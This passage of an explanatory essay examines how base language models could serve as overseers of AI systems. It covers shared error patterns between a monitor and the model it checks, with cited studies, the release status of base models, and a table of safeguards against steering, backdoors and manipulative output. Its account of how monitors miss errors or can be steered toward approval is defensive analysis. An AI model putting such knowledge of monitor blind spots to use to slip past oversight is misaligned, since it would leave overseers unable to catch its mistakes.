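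The exam and mathematics scores rose, but the model got worse at choosing how an ordinary description continues, which is closer to what advocates of base models value. This is only one pair of runs on a small model, and neither version was tested on predicting people. Running both on SimBench would be a simple way to measure any loss of that ability.

Some developers go further and put moral lessons and refusals into pretraining data, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. Such text shows how developers want an assistant to behave rather than how people write.

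Most base releases include instruction data or other early steps towards an assistant, according to Arcee AI's documentation. The company released two base versions of the same model so that researchers could avoid this problem. *Trinity-Large-Base* describes a version that had finished all 17 trillion tokens of pretraining, including midtraining. The other version, TrueBase, was saved earlier, after 10 trillion tokens and before the model had seen any instruction data. *Trinity Large* calls it what "many would consider a true base model".

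### Shared blind spots

An overseer that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks will approve them. Suppose an AI system and its overseer are each right on 90% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, they share half of the remaining possible agreement:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

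Both are then wrong on 5.5% of cases, so the overseer misses 55% of the system's mistakes instead of 10%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to count whether two models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are. They then had nine tuned models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

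Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that this trend was stronger among tuned models. This gives some reason to expect a base model to be a more independent judge, but none of their judges was a base model. The base model that a system was tuned from may be a poor judge of that system, because the two share most of their training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes.

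Choosing a model from another developer may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the study subtracts the outcome from each forecast, so an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Even two forecasters who always said about 50% would have highly correlated errors.

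The log ratio and WeightWatch both require the base model that the AI system came from, but a forecast of how residents or reviewers will react is more useful as an independent check if it comes from an unrelated model. An overseer who wants to use either method alongside such a forecast would therefore need two base models.

### Who can use a base model

AI companies can use their own base models for oversight, as Anthropic did in the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, but outsiders depend on what developers release. These are some of the larger or better-documented examples:

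| Developer | Base model | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | May include AI-written text |
| Arcee AI | Trinity-Large-TrueBase | 398 billion | No instruction data |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | Not fully disclosed |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | Public; includes instructions and reasoning |

An older model may be the best at predicting people. Qwen2.5-72B fitted human responses better than any other model that Binz and colleagues tested on Psych-201. They note that the latest Qwen generations have no available base models of comparable size.

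TrueBase also takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the council would need a server with several AI chips to run it. It can handle only about 8,000 tokens at once, which limits how many past reviews fit in a prompt. A smaller model would be cheaper and easier to run, but SimBench's results suggest it would usually forecast opinion less accurately.

### Comparing safeguards

Four safeguards deal with different parts of the problem:

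| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the probabilities of permitted answers | Exposure to abusive or manipulative text | Steering, backdoors and wrong guesses about the author |
| Never act on generated text | Running dangerous code or following harmful advice | A misleading forecast |
| Compare forecasts with new answers from people | Common errors, outdated opinions and memorised surveys | Rare triggers and mistakes that people also make |
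| Add a tuned judge from another developer | Mistakes specific to one model | Mistakes that both models make |

Reading only probabilities takes the fewest resources, and the overseer can also check that the permitted answers receive most of the probability. If the overseer also wants predicted reasons, staff can read them as suggestions about what to check, but no program should follow them as instructions or insert them into the next prompt.

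Comparing the forecasts with new human answers is the only direct way to test whether they match people. The questions should be written after the model's training, so that it can't have memorised the results. A random sample of letters will usually miss a rare trigger, so the council should also sample letters that the model approved with unusual confidence. Even then, reviewers will miss the kind of false discounts involved in the human-simulator problem.

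A tuned judge can look for things that are hard to ask a base model about, such as forged log entries or claims of legal approval. Sending a letter to a person whenever either model objects catches the most bad letters, but it also adds false alarms. If each model misses 10% of bad letters, the pair would miss 1% with independent mistakes and 5.5% with the overlap in the earlier example.

The council can limit the damage from all these failures by letting the base model add human reviews but never cancel one. An attacker who steers the model towards "approved" is then no better off than if the council had no base model. This works only while the council keeps doing the reviews it would have done without the model, and it may be tempted to cut them if the model seems to work well.
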